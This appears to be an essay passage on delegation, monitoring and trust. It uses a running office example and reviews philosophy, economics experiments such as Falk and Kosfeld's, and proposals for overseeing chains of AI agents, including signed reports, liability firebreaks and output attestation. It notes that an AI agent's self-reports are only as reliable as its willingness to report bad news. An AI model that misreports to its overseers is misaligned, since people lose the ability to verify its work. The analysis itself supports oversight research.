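*Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) reviews research on why overseers can't always rely on others to alert them to problems. Clients complain when an official wrongly refuses them a benefit but not when the official wrongly grants one, just as students protest only against marks that are too low. Ana's guests would likewise complain about a bad lunch, but probably not about one that cost her three times too much. Overseers can also get too many warnings. In a study of American courts, a judge's dissent can alert the Supreme Court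 to a questionable ruling, but a judge with extreme views may dissent over trifles so often that the Court stops paying attention.

Lupia and McCubbins built a model of when an alarm is worth believing. An informed party says that an agency's proposal is better or worse for the legislature than existing policy. With probability *v*, the truth is revealed, and the party incurs a penalty *t* if it lied. The expected penalty for lying is therefore *t* × *v*.

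Suppose Marta tells Ana that Paolo's room is unsuitable. If being caught lying would cost Marta goodwill worth €200, and the chance of being caught is 0.3, lying costs her €60 on average. If Ana knows that Marta could gain at most €40 from a change of venue, she can believe the warning. If Marta might gain €500 because her brother owns the other venue, Ana can rule out only the lies that would earn Marta less than €60.

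Besides a penalty and a chance of verification, two other conditions make an alarm informative: the informant wants the same outcome as the legislature, or an informed party has visibly spent resources to act. In the model, an agency spends resources to make a proposal, so the legislature can infer that the agency isn't after a trivial change. Similarly, a guest who writes two pages about the lunch probably minds more than one who ticks a box. Lupia and McCubbins find that, apart from extreme cases, none of the four conditions is necessary or sufficient by itself. If all four are missing and patrols are too expensive, the legislature can't tell good proposals from bad ones, and delegation amounts to abdication.

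Many of the monitoring options in Tomašev and colleagues' framework are versions of these two methods. A delegator that asks an agent for its status every minute is patrolling, which takes far less effort with software than with a congressional committee. An agent that warns when it runs low on resources is raising an alarm about itself, and the alarm's reliability depends on the agent's willingness to report bad news. Lupia and McCubbins, who also count the agency's own reports as fire alarms, would look for a penalty for misreporting or a chance that the report will be verified.

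The framework includes something close to a penalty. The delegate puts down a deposit before starting, and the delegator accepts the result unless it challenges the work within a fixed period by depositing the same amount. If an automatic procedure can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides. The deposits discourage both sides from bluffing, but they don't help a delegator who fails to notice a fault before the period ends.

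### When the delegate delegates

Paolo may hire an events agency, which hires a caterer. Ana has an agreement only with Paolo, and the agency may not want him to know which caterer it uses, in case he hires it directly next time. So Ana can't inspect the caterer's kitchen, and she may not know that a caterer is involved. Baqueta et al. observe that most computational models of trust don't cover this situation, because they treat each delegation as a single episode. Their model follows the chain and chooses partners by past performance, reputation and references. It did especially well in simulations where agents' behaviour could change over time.

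Tomašev and colleagues propose that each delegate monitor the next and sign a report on it. The agency checks the caterer and sends Paolo a signed summary. Paolo checks the agency's own work and passes the summary to Ana with his report. Ana then monitors how well Paolo and the agency can monitor, rather than monitoring the caterer herself. The researchers suggest that an independent body could certify that ability.

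Even good monitors fail to pass on some information. If Paolo and the agency each detect and report nine out of ten of the faults they should, Ana learns of about 81 of every 100 faults in the catering. With five such intermediaries, she would learn of about 59. Reports also take time to reach her, so she may not learn of a fault until after lunch, even if everyone reports honestly.

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a scheme in which the software that runs an AI agent, rather than the language model itself, computes a digital fingerprint of each output and signs it. After an incident, investigators can establish which operator released that exact output and whether the operator above had authorised the link between them. They can then withdraw the right party's authority. The paper states explicitly that a signature shows who issued an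 output but doesn't show that the output is true. The signature also can't show that the output was harmless or stop anyone from producing it.

Ordinary activity logs provide even less. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proves that logs and causal traces are not, in general, enough to work out which actions an agent performed under which delegation. For example, an AI agent might have Ana's permission to buy train tickets for the workshop and a separate permission to book her private trips. The log shows that it bought a ticket to Milan at 9:14, and the trace shows which step of the program led to the purchase, but neither necessarily shows which permission the agent was using. Guessing from the time doesn't work if the agent was handling both tasks that morning. The paper proposes recording who has authorised what separately from what happened, and linking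 the two records.

Under Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, if the caterer never arrives, Ana holds Paolo liable, Paolo holds the agency liable, and the agency holds the caterer liable, so nobody can escape liability by blaming a subcontractor. For long chains they add "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human at the top for renewed authority. An agency that accepts liability can compensate Ana for the missing lunch, while one that stops and asks may give her time to order another.

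## Whether control is the opposite of trust

Deposits, signed reports and liability clauses protect Ana if Paolo, the agency or the caterer lets her down. On a common view, the more she relies on such protection, the less she trusts the people doing the work. The argument for this view is short:

1. To trust someone is to accept being vulnerable to what they do, whether or not one can monitor them.
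2. To monitor someone is to reduce that vulnerability.
3. So people monitor others only as far as they don't trust them.

The first premise comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, expecting that party to do something important, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party".

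The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. The definition concerns what Ana is willing to accept. She could be willing to leave the workshop to Paolo without monitoring him and still read his contracts to learn how he negotiates. The argument needs a further premise, that people monitor only to escape a vulnerability they are unwilling to accept.

The second premise also needs care, because vulnerability depends on how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of lending a car to a teenager. Buying extra insurance limits the harm from a crash and doesn't undermine the trust, but driving behind the teenager to make trouble less likely plausibly does. Similarly, Ana can insist on a refundable room and still trust Paolo. The distinction isn't perfect, because if she insured herself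 against theft by Paolo alone, he would have good reason to feel distrusted, even though the policy wouldn't make theft less likely.

### What trust is supposed to exclude

Philosophers who see a conflict between trust and monitoring explain it differently. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which set the terms of the modern debate, describes trusting as letting someone else look after something one values, with some discretion over how. If Ana has to approve every choice Paolo makes, he has no discretion left, so in this sense she no longer trusts him, whatever she thinks of him. If she only reviews his choices after the workshop, he has already used his discretion.

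Baier also called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even if they were healthy before. She is claiming that inspection can damage trust over time, which doesn't settle whether the two can exist together.

Keren's *Trust and Belief* treats the conflict between trust and control as part of what trust is. Keren borrows an idea that Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, used to explain authority. An order gives a soldier a reason to act, and also a reason not to act on certain reasons of his own. Raz called this a preemptive reason. For Keren, believing that someone is trustworthy similarly gives a person a reason not to act on her reasons for taking precautions, and she trusts only if she responds to that reason. On this account, a shopkeeper who leaves an employee alone with the till but switches on a camera to watch him doesn't trust him, even if she believes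 that he won't steal.

On this account, it matters why she switches on the camera. If she wants the recording only to train future staff, she isn't taking a precaution, and the employee can't complain of distrust. If she is so nervous about him that she forgets to switch it on, he works unobserved but she still doesn't trust him.

*Is it rational to trust?* (Wanderer and Townsend, 2013) discusses the apparent tension between trusting and being rational. In one case, a parent watches the babysitter through a video link. It seems rational to look at evidence that takes no effort to get, but a parent who looks at it all evening doesn't seem to trust the babysitter. Keren answers that the parent's belief in the babysitter can rest on good evidence and also be a reason to stop collecting more. In Keren's example, a parent hears the child crying but goes on watching a show, because "we can trust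 Sarah". This is sensible if the child cries for a minute, but not if the child screams for an hour. Keren allows for this, since trust comes in degrees and the reason against taking precautions can be weaker or stronger.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (a different Nguyen from Longin's co-author) describes in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* a form of trust that people can have in objects as well as in other people. Trusting something in this way means being disposed not to question whether it will do its job, and to resist such questions when they arise. A beginner at rock climbing may know that modern ropes hardly ever break and still worry about the rope halfway up a wall. An experienced climber on the same rope doesn't think about it, and so fully trusts the rope that the beginner only relies on.

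Nguyen had a similar experience after another driver swerved across a country road and hit his car head-on. His opinion of the average driver's goodwill didn't change, and he relied on other drivers as much as before, but he could no longer put them out of his mind.

Keren and Nguyen can disagree about the same behaviour. Suppose Ana looks through Paolo's contracts every Friday out of habit, with her mind on something else. If she keeps up the habit to guard against his mistakes, Keren's account implies that she doesn't fully trust him, because she is taking a precaution. On Nguyen's account, she might still trust him, because she isn't actively wondering about him. If she checks nothing but lies awake wondering whether he has ordered the lunch, Nguyen's account implies that she doesn't trust him.

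### Counting the checks that people skip

One way to measure trust is by how much monitoring people give up, since states of mind are hard to observe. Mariarosaria Taddeo's *Modelling Trust in Artificial Agents* (2010) treats trust as something that saves effort for the delegator, who neither performs the task nor supervises it. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò's *Trust does not need to be human* (2021) applies a similar idea to medical AI. In their view, a doctor trusts a system when she relies on it with little monitoring or control of whatever makes it trustworthy. Neither account requires the delegate to have goodwill, so both can apply to software.

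This kind of measure is practical. If Ana could read ten contracts and reads two, she has forgone eight checks. But the number depends on what a mistake would cost and how long checking takes, as well as on her opinion of Paolo. Suppose she thinks each contract has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, and reading one takes €5 worth of her time. If a mistake would cost €100, reading the contract saves her €1 on average, which is less than her time is worth. If it would cost €10,000, reading saves her €100 on average. She will skip the first contract and read the second, although she thinks equally well of Paolo's work on both.

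A defender of the measure could reply that Ana does trust Paolo less with the large contract, because she is less willing to leave it to him. That is a reasonable way to use the word, but trust in this sense isn't an opinion about Paolo, so he has no reason to take the check as an insult.

### Control as an addition to trust

Castelfranchi and Falcone accept that control conflicts with trust in the delegate, but they argue that a delegator also needs trust in the outcome, which control can increase. *Issues of trust and control on agent autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2002) describes control as "trust-building" because it can give a delegator enough trust to go ahead when her opinion of the delegate's willingness and competence wouldn't be enough.

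A simple formula shows how this could work. Let t be Ana's trust in Paolo, expressed as the probability that he will get the task right, and let c be the share of his failures that she expects to catch and repair in time. If we ignore outside circumstances:

trust in the outcome = t + (1 − t) × c

The table shows what share of Paolo's failures Ana must catch to be 95% or 99% confident of the result.

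| Trust in Paolo | Share she must catch for 95% confidence | Share she must catch for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 95% |
| 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 95% | 0% | 80% |

The argument that control and trust are opposites is right to the extent that, for a given level of confidence, Ana needs less control if she trusts Paolo more. But the confidence she needs can change. If she trusts Paolo at 95% and needs to be 99% sure, she has to catch 80% of his failures. If she trusts him at only 80% but can accept 95% confidence, she has to catch only 75%. So close control doesn't show that a delegator thinks badly of the delegate.

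Castelfranchi and Falcone may even have conceded too much. They define trust in the delegate as a belief, and Ana can believe that a contract is almost certainly fine and still read it. On their definition, her reading it suggests at most that this belief isn't strong enough for her purpose. Control and trust in the delegate would be incompatible only if trusting included declining to take precautions, as it does for Keren.

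Another objection is that trust in the outcome isn't really trust. If Ana redid all of Paolo's work, she could be nearly certain of the result without trusting him with anything. Durante, in *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?*, illustrates the difference with a producer who hires a band. She can have the band sign a contract that compensates her if they don't perform, or have them mime to a recording so that the concert goes ahead even if they aren't fit to play. But if she wants to show that they are great live performers, she has to trust them to play well. She may be equally confident in each case, but only her confidence in the live performance depends on how well they play.

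This objection is partly about words, since Castelfranchi and Falcone could call the first two arrangements "security" without changing their theory. But the difference matters in practice, because if the recording fails halfway through the concert, the producer will have to rely on the musicians.

Durante also denies that people ever choose between trust and control, but uses "control" more narrowly, to mean having relevant and reliable, but incomplete, information about a situation. If Ana knew nothing about Paolo, she would have no basis for trusting him. If she could predict everything he would do, she would be relying on him without needing to trust him. On this view, trust always combines some control with some lack of it. This argument concerns what Ana knows, and it doesn't settle whether she may read the contracts.

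### The trust that control requires

Castelfranchi and Falcone add that control itself depends on trust in the monitor, in any authority supposed to act on the monitor's findings, and in the delegate's behaviour under monitoring. Suppose Ana asks Marta to check Paolo's contracts, and only the company's director can cancel one. Ana has to trust Paolo to give Marta every contract, Marta to notice any problems, and the director to cancel a faulty contract in time.

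If Ana puts each of these at 90%, she can expect to catch and repair about 73% of Paolo's failures. If she trusts Paolo at 80%, her confidence in the result rises to about 95%. But this calculation is only right if the three probabilities don't depend on why Paolo fails. A check that needs his cooperation is weakest when he means to cheat. He will probably hand over his bad contracts along with the good ones if he is merely careless, but if he is taking money from the owner of the room, he will try to hide that contract. If he shows Marta only half of the contracts that she ought to stop, she and the director will prevent only about 41% of the failures, and Ana's confidence should fall to 88%.

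Legal safeguards also depend on trust. As Durante points out, people may sign a contract because they distrust each other, but the contract protects them only if they can trust a court to enforce it. People who doubt the court may use a technical device that prevents the breach, but then they have to trust the device.

Ana could avoid depending on Marta by reading the contracts herself, but then she would depend on her own attention and knowledge of contracts. Hinchman and Westlund argue in *Trust, Mistrust, and Autonomy* (2023) that people can't escape the risk of misplaced trust by trusting only themselves. A person's own judgement is fallible too, and she needs critics to correct it. Some of those critics may deserve her trust even though she thinks they don't.

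Control still requires trust, but it can replace a demanding kind with an easier one. Ana has to trust Paolo's judgement about rooms, prices and people if she leaves the workshop entirely to him. If she has Marta check the room, she only has to trust Marta to compare the number of seats with the number of guests.

### Whether monitors need monitors

If Ana needs Marta because she can't leave Paolo unchecked, she may also need someone to check Marta, and then someone to check that person. The checking would never end if it were reasonable to trust people only after checking them. Hinchman and Westlund argue that trust can be reasonable without prior evidence that a person is trustworthy, but that the truster must respond to evidence that the person isn't. Ana may therefore stop at Marta, as long as she would notice and react if Marta turned out to be careless or biased.

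Their answer works only if there are signs to notice, and Hinchman and Westlund acknowledge that a skilled manipulator may leave none. They also argue that online recruiters for the Islamic State damaged their young victims' ability to recognise warning signs at all. Part of the remedy has to come from the trusted person. On Hinchman and Westlund's account, someone who deserves trust takes some responsibility for pointing out important evidence against trusting them. For example, if Marta's brother owns a rival venue, she should tell Ana before giving an opinion on Paolo's room. Hinchman and Westlund are writing about personal autonomy rather than oversight, but the same standard would suit an auditor.

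Ana can also stop the regress because each further monitor has fewer failures left to catch. If Paolo fails 20% of the time and Marta catches three-quarters of his failures, he fails undetected 5% of the time. A second monitor as good as Marta would reduce this to 1.25%, and a third to about 0.3%. Eventually another monitor will cost more than the remaining failures, and Ana can reasonably accept the risk.

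These figures assume that each monitor actually checks. In Keren's example, two doctors, Tim and Tom, have to diagnose the same patient. If Tim accepts a diagnosis only because Tom believes it, and Tom believes it only because Tim does, neither belief has any support, and neither doctor could keep his once he found out. Two other doctors, Reina and Rebecca, each examine the patient before comparing conclusions, so their agreement supports the diagnosis. Ana's case is like Tim and Tom's if Marta and the accounts department each approve a contract only because they expect the other to read it. She then has two signatures on a contract that neither of them has checked.

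The example also suggests how a small group can manage without a final monitor. Paolo can check Marta's slides while Marta checks his contracts, as long as each examines the other's work instead of trusting that it was done properly.

Sometimes the last check can be an object. Ana might use a booking form that rejects any room with fewer than 30 seats. The form has no motives, so it won't try to deceive her, but its programmer may have made a mistake. She can test it by entering a 20-seat room. Climbers learn to trust their equipment in a similar way. Nguyen describes a training method in which they jump off the wall repeatedly, from a little higher each time, until being caught by the rope bores them. Here testing helps to produce trust, so a person who is checking something now may come to trust it later.

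### An audit, a phone call, a law and an anaesthetic

Suppose a hospital compares its surgeons' results once a year, and one surgeon welcomes the comparison. Nguyen's account can explain why this needn't show distrust. Nguyen imagines a researcher, Esi, who studies how unreliable human memory is but never doubts her own memory in particular cases, such as what she had for breakfast. Similarly, the hospital can examine a surgeon's yearly results and still let her operate unsupervised on Tuesday.

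Keren would probably describe the surgeon's attitude differently. Someone who only offers evidence can consistently complain that the listener failed to weigh the other evidence, but someone who says "take my word for it" can't, because the complaint would withdraw the invitation. A surgeon who says "look at my figures" is offering evidence, so a hospital that relies on the figures isn't taking her word about her results, although it may still trust her to operate. Her willingness to be audited may count slightly in her favour, since a surgeon with poor results has more to fear from an audit, but a surgeon who overestimates her skill would welcome one too.

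A parent's check on a reliable teenager is harder to defend. Suppose a father phones the host of a party to make sure his daughter is there, although she has always been where she said she would be. Castelfranchi and Falcone could say that he has a high opinion of her and that the call adds a little to his trust in the outcome. She could fairly answer that, given her record, he shouldn't have called. Keren's account supports her, because if her father believes she is reliable, that belief gives him a reason not to act on his worry.

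Keren accepts that when the stakes are high enough, a person can sensibly take precautions against something she firmly believes won't happen. The father's call would then be reasonable even though he doesn't fully trust his daughter. Or he may know that his fear is unfounded and be unable to put it aside, as Nguyen was after the crash. In either case, his call is poor evidence of how reliable he thinks his daughter is. The amount of checking matters too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that negligible monitoring leaves trust intact, but that secretly driving behind someone all the way home to make sure they go there ends it. A single call is much closer to negligible monitoring.

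Now suppose Ana checks every payment Paolo makes above €10,000 only because the law requires a second person to do so. Like the shopkeeper who records her employee for a training film, she isn't guarding against him, so on Keren's account her trust is unaffected. In Keren's reverse case, a captain orders a sergeant to act as if he trusts a certain private. The sergeant obeys and takes no precautions, but he doesn't trust the private at all. In both cases a rule or an order determines whether someone checks, so counting the checks would give the wrong answer about trust.

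This case is easy for Castelfranchi and Falcone. Ana's check can catch errors whatever her motive, so it can raise her trust in the outcome without revealing how much she trusts Paolo. One could test her trust in him by asking what she would do if parliament repealed the law. If she would still read every payment as closely because she worried about Paolo's honesty, the law was only hiding her distrust.

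Finally, some delegators don't check because they can't. A patient under a general anaesthetic is completely vulnerable to the surgeon and monitors nothing, but she may have agreed to the operation only because she would otherwise die, while expecting it to go badly. Nguyen quotes a trail-running manual that warns runners not to trust the churned-up ground beside stiles and bridges. Runners may have nowhere else to step, so they have to rely on ground they distrust, much as the patient relies on the surgeon. According to Keren, a person who can't take precautions can still trust, if she would be willing to do without them even when they were available. So it matters whether the patient would want a second surgeon to watch if the hospital offered one.

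Forgoing monitoring can indicate trust only when monitoring was possible. A doctor who follows a diagnostic program's advice without examining its reasoning may trust the program, or she may have no way to examine it. To find out which, one would have to give her a practical way to check the advice and see whether she used it.

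## Whether being controlled makes a delegate more reliable

The calculations so far have treated Paolo's reliability as fixed. If he gets nine contracts out of ten right, he does so whether or not Ana reads them. But knowing that she reads them may make him more or less reliable, and economists and psychologists disagree about which.

Economists who study delegation usually start from penalties. Suppose Paolo would pay €10 to avoid proofreading a contract, and would lose €50 if he were caught in a careless mistake. He will proofread when he thinks Ana is more than 20% likely to check, so more checking should produce more care. Psychologists have found that people also work well out of interest in the task, pride or a wish to repay someone's confidence, and that outside pressure can weaken these motives, an effect called crowding out. On this view, Paolo may feel responsible for the workshop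 because Ana left it to him, and feel less responsible once she starts reading his contracts.

Monitoring can discipline a delegate and crowd out their motivation at the same time. The economist Bruno Frey suggested in 1993 that the disciplining effect should be stronger when the two parties hardly know each other, and the crowding-out effect stronger when they have a personal relationship that monitoring can damage.

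### A minimum that can backfire

The best-known experiment on the subject is in Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). The delegate started with 120 points and the delegator with none. The delegator first decided whether to require the delegate to give up a small minimum or leave the amount entirely to the delegate. The delegator received two points for each one the delegate gave up. Delegates stated in advance what they would give in either case.

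| Minimum available to the delegator | Average given if she imposed it | Average given if she left the delegate free |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 points | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 points | 25.4 | 26.7 |

A delegator who insisted on at least 5 points got about half as much as one who insisted on nothing. Most of the delegates who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. Many delegators seem to have foreseen this, since about seven in ten chose not to impose a minimum of 5 or 10, and about half chose not to impose one of 20.

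The averages combine people who respond in opposite ways. A minimum forces selfish delegates to give more, and it may lead generous ones to give less. If a share s of delegates would otherwise give nothing, the minimum is m, and the others reduce their gift by d on average but stay above the minimum, then control pays only if

s × m > (1 − s) × d

If four in ten delegates are selfish, a minimum of 10 points increases total giving if the other six each reduce their gifts by less than about 6.7 points. A minimum of 5 increases it only if they each give less than about 3.3 points less. If people resent a small restriction nearly as much as a large one, the small one is more likely to backfire, which fits Falk and Kosfeld's results.

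In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011) repeated the experiment four times with the two lower minimums and 476 students. Generous delegates again gave less when controlled, but this reduction was usually too small to significantly undermine the minimum's effect on selfish delegates. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the outcome as "mixed". It lists no other replication, although several later experiments have reproduced the basic effect as a starting point for testing something else.

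Ziegelmeyer and his colleagues also asked participants how motivated they would be in imaginary workplaces with more or less control. The answers resembled those Falk and Kosfeld had collected with the same questions. To find out why the questionnaire replicated better than the game, the researchers had 228 more people play the game for a flat fee, so that nobody's choices affected anybody's earnings. In this version, the hidden costs of control clearly outweighed its benefits.

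One possible explanation is that generosity costs no real money in an imaginary game, so people who are left alone promise a lot and have more to take back when they are controlled. Another is that they can act on resentment without losing any money. Either way, employees probably overstate how strongly they would react to closer control, at least where their own money is involved.

### Audits between strangers and acquaintances

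Setting a minimum limits the delegate's choices but involves no monitoring. Dickinson and Villeval (2004), in *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?*, tested monitoring with delegates who did real work. In ten sessions in Lyon, 182 students played 20 rounds each, half of them as delegators. The delegate had one minute to uncover a hidden curve on a screen by clicking along it, and the height reached counted as output. Delegates lost points for clicking fast, about 20 on average to reach the target height of 75.

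Before each round, the delegator chose the probability of an audit, in steps of 0.1, and the delegate learned what it was. Probabilities up to 0.2 were free, 0.5 cost the delegator 15 points, and a guaranteed audit cost 84. The delegate earned 100 points unless an audit showed an output below 75. In that case the delegate earned 60, or 20 if the output was below 40. The delegate could always reach an output of 40 without fast clicks. Raising the output from 40 to 75 cost about 20 points and saved 40 if there was an audit, so a delegate who cared only about money would do it when the audit probability was at least 0.5.

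To test Frey's idea, the researchers had everyone play ten rounds with strangers, changing partners each time, and ten with the same partner. The fixed pairs first interviewed each other for five minutes about things like hobbies and favourite music, then sat side by side. In half of the sessions the delegator earned 2.5 points per unit of output, and in the other half she received a flat 180 points regardless of output.

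Monitoring mostly worked as economists would expect. The share of delegates who produced less than 40 fell from 18% without monitoring to 4% with any monitoring. But money didn't fully explain how much delegates produced. About a quarter of delegates reached 75 when the audit probability was zero, and nearly a third did when it was between 0.1 and 0.3, although they would have earned more by stopping earlier.

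Dickinson and Villeval then estimated how much output changed with each 0.1 increase in the audit probability, allowing for the difficulty of the curve and other factors.

| | Strangers | Acquainted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Delegator earns more from higher output | +1.09 | about 0 |
| Delegator receives a flat fee | +1.16 | +1.64 |

With a flat fee, the difference between strangers and acquaintances was small enough to be due to chance. But when the delegator profited from the work, monitoring improved strangers' output and had no effect on acquaintances' output. Without monitoring, acquaintances' output was about 4.3 units higher than strangers'. These estimates imply that acquaintances did better than strangers up to an audit probability of about 0.4 and worse above it.

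Dickinson and Villeval interpret this as crowding out, and in the abstract of the version published in 2008 they again report that effort suffers when monitoring exceeds a certain threshold. Their estimates support a weaker claim, that the benefit of monitoring disappears among acquaintances. Average output among acquaintances did decline over part of the range, but in a simple comparison at audit probabilities above 0.5, the difference from strangers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14).

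Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because the delegators chose how much to monitor and monitored more after a poor round. In a fixed pair, the extra monitoring fell on the person who had just done badly and might do so again, so heavy monitoring would go with low output even if it had no effect. Among strangers, it usually fell on somebody else. This can't be the whole explanation, because delegators with a flat fee reacted to poor rounds in much the same way, and their monitoring remained useful among acquaintances. People who know each other seem to object to monitoring mainly when the monitor stands to profit.

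Delegators chose an audit probability of zero in only 53 of 1,820 rounds, even though acquainted delegators earned more on average in those rounds than in rounds with heavy monitoring. The difference is hard to interpret because the few who did not monitor may have been the ones with reliable partners.

### Taking checklists away

In a laboratory, delegates meet a delegator for an hour and have no job to lose. *Is This Really Kneaded?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2025) instead reports an experiment at a large German bakery chain where many employees disliked filling in checklists. The researchers asked workers and managers how useful each list was and how long it took. The firm then dropped two of the worst-scoring lists in a randomly chosen half of its shops.

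Friebel and colleagues report in a 2026 version of the paper that sales rose in those shops and far fewer shop managers left, without any increase in measurable problems. Employees didn't seem to spend the time they saved on production. But their sense that management trusted them rose from 5.2 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, and their commitment to the workplace rose from 4.8 to 5.1, according to *When Checklists Backfire*, a summary by RFBerlin, the research institute that issued the 2026 version. These changes are modest, and they may not have caused the higher sales that accompanied them.

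Because the firm chose the shops at random, this is better evidence of cause and effect than Dickinson and Villeval's comparison of high and low audit probabilities. But it concerns only two lists, which employees had singled out as burdensome and nearly useless. The gains also came entirely from shops whose regional managers had predicted that dropping the lists would help, so removing them everywhere would have been partly wasted effort. Afterwards the firm abolished one list that employees found demeaning in all its shops, and kept another that helped them coordinate production.

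In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 people to study workplace monitoring, such as software that records keystrokes or calls. The average correlation between monitoring and performance was close to zero, and monitored people reported slightly more stress. Attitudes were better where the monitoring was open and not very intrusive. The near-zero average could mean that monitoring makes little difference to anyone, or that it helps in some workplaces and does damage in others.

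Averages can also mislead when researchers are more likely to publish striking results. *Financial Incentives and Performance*, by Cala, Havranek and colleagues, gathers 1,568 estimates of how payment affects performance. Payment, like control, is an outside pressure that psychologists suspect of crowding out motivation. After correction for publication bias, the effects in field experiments were tiny or zero, whatever the task or the size of the reward. Nobody seems to have done a comparable analysis of studies using the Falk and Kosfeld game, so we don't know how much the same bias affects them.

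### Contracts and trust between firms

Management researchers have asked a similar question about companies that depend on each other as partners, suppliers or customers. A detailed contract is a form of control because it sets out duties, inspections and penalties. Some researchers regard contracts and trust as substitutes, because a company that trusts its supplier can spend less on lawyers and because a long list of penalties may look like an accusation. Others regard them as complements that make each other more useful.

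T. K. Das and Bing-Sheng Teng argued in *Between Trust and Control* (1998) that a firm's confidence in its partner's cooperation comes from both trust and control, and that more of one doesn't have to mean less of the other. Their "confidence" is close to what Castelfranchi and Falcone call trust in the outcome. They thought the effect of control on trust depends on the form of control. Strict rules and close measurement may undermine trust, while shared norms and joint goal-setting can strengthen it.

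In *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* (2002), Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger tested the two views with a survey on outsourced computing services. Customers with more customised contracts also tended to have more open and cooperative relationships with their suppliers, and having both was associated with better results. Poppo and Zenger suggest that drafting a contract makes both sides discuss what they expect and what could go wrong. The relationship then helps when something happens that the contract doesn't cover.

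Most later research supports them. *Revisiting the Interplay Between Contractual and Relational Governance* (Cao and Lumineau, 2015) combined 149 studies of about 33,000 relationships between organisations. Contracts, trust and cooperative norms generally occurred together, and were jointly associated with better performance and less opportunism.

"Complements" can mean two things here, however. One is that firms with more trust also have more detailed contracts, which a correlation between the two can show. The other is that a contract improves results more when there is already trust. That is a claim about d in the equation

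performance = a + b × contract + c × trust + d × contract × trust

Contracts and trust are complements in this sense if d is positive, and substitutes if it is negative. We cannot infer the sign or size of d from how often firms have both, just as two medicines may be useless in combination even though many patients take both.

Nor does a positive correlation show that contracts leave trust undamaged. Imagine that firms rate their trust in suppliers from 0 to 100, and that a detailed contract always lowers the rating by 5 points. Old suppliers get 80 without such a contract and 75 with one, and new suppliers get 50 and 45. If there are equally many of each, and 80% of the old suppliers but only 20% of the new ones have detailed contracts (perhaps because the firm gives its old suppliers the large orders), the averages come out like this:

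- with a detailed contract: 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 45 = 69
- without one: 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 50 = 56

A survey would find 13 points more trust in relationships with detailed contracts, even though every contract reduced trust. Researchers can adjust for the age of a relationship and the size of the order, but not for everything that influences a firm's choice of contract. Surveys also miss many relationships that broke down. And if the same manager rates the contract, the trust and the results, a good mood or a recent success can raise all three ratings.

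*Rethinking Control and Trust Dynamics in and between Organizations* (Lumineau, Long and colleagues, 2023) proposes a framework for combining research on individuals and firms. It has six parts: constructs (what "control" and "trust" refer to), interactions between the two, actors, changes over time, outcomes and context. Much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from differences on these points. Falk and Kosfeld studied strangers and a single decision about a restriction, while Poppo and Zenger asked about working relationships in which the contract was one subject among many. Both findings can hold, because a person can resent an imposed minimum and still welcome a contract that she helped to write.

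### What makes control help or harm

How delegates respond to control depends on who imposes it. In another version of their game, Falk and Kosfeld set the minimum of 10 points themselves, and delegates gave considerably more than when a delegator had imposed the same minimum. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* describes a three-player game in which control prevents the agent from returning a favour to an investor. Hidden costs appeared even though the controller and the agent gained from the same outcomes, but they were smaller when the control came from an impersonal rule. If Paolo's company requires a second signature on every contract, he has little reason to take it personally when Ana has to sign his.

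Control may also lose its benefits when a person no longer exercises it. *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) compared control by a human with control by an algorithm. Human control raised performance but reduced trust afterwards, while control by the algorithm did not change performance. This fits poorly with Frey's theory, which predicts that impersonal monitoring will discipline people best. Output and trust can also move in opposite directions, so an employer who looks only at this month's output may miss harm that comes later.

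Researchers disagree about whether delegates punish distrust or reward trust. The higher gifts under a minimum that nobody had chosen suggest that delegates punish distrust. But controlled delegates give about as much when a neutral third party chose to control them as when the delegator did, while uncontrolled delegates give more if the delegator herself chose not to control them. This suggests that delegates reward trust, but only if they know that the delegator could have controlled them and decided not to. Paolo would not have this reason to give more if Ana had just forgotten to read the contracts.

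What people infer from control depends on what they already think of the controller. Dickinson and Villeval mention a field experiment in call centres in which employees generally cheated more when monitoring was laxer, but those who considered their employer fair didn't respond to changes in monitoring. The firm could have monitored these employees less without losing anything, but it would first have had to identify them.

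Control may also help the delegate do his work. The bakery chain, for example, kept the checklist that helped employees coordinate production. Paolo may be glad if Ana reads his draft contracts and points out a clause that would cause him trouble later, but if she only counts his mistakes, she doesn't help him avoid the next one. Restrictions can also be more acceptable when they apply to both sides, and in some versions of the game the hidden cost disappears when the minimum also binds the delegator.

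Finally, the effect of monitoring may depend on how close the relationship is. Dickinson and Villeval cite a survey of managers that supports Frey. Managers worked fewer hours when their chief executive monitored them more closely, but more hours when a distant parent company did. However, hours aren't the same as effort, and chief executives may watch most closely the managers who are already slackening. In Dickinson and Villeval's own experiment, the acquainted pairs had talked to each other, but they also played together for ten rounds, so either the acquaintance or the chance to retaliate could explain why monitoring stopped working. Ana and Paolo know each other and can also retaliate, so it makes no practical difference to them which explanation is right.

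### Delegates that are programs

In 2002 Castelfranchi and Falcone expected artificial agents to be too simple for control to affect them in this way. This was reasonable at the time, because a program that bought goods in an electronic marketplace had no representation of its user's opinion of it. The user could therefore inspect every purchase without making the next one worse.

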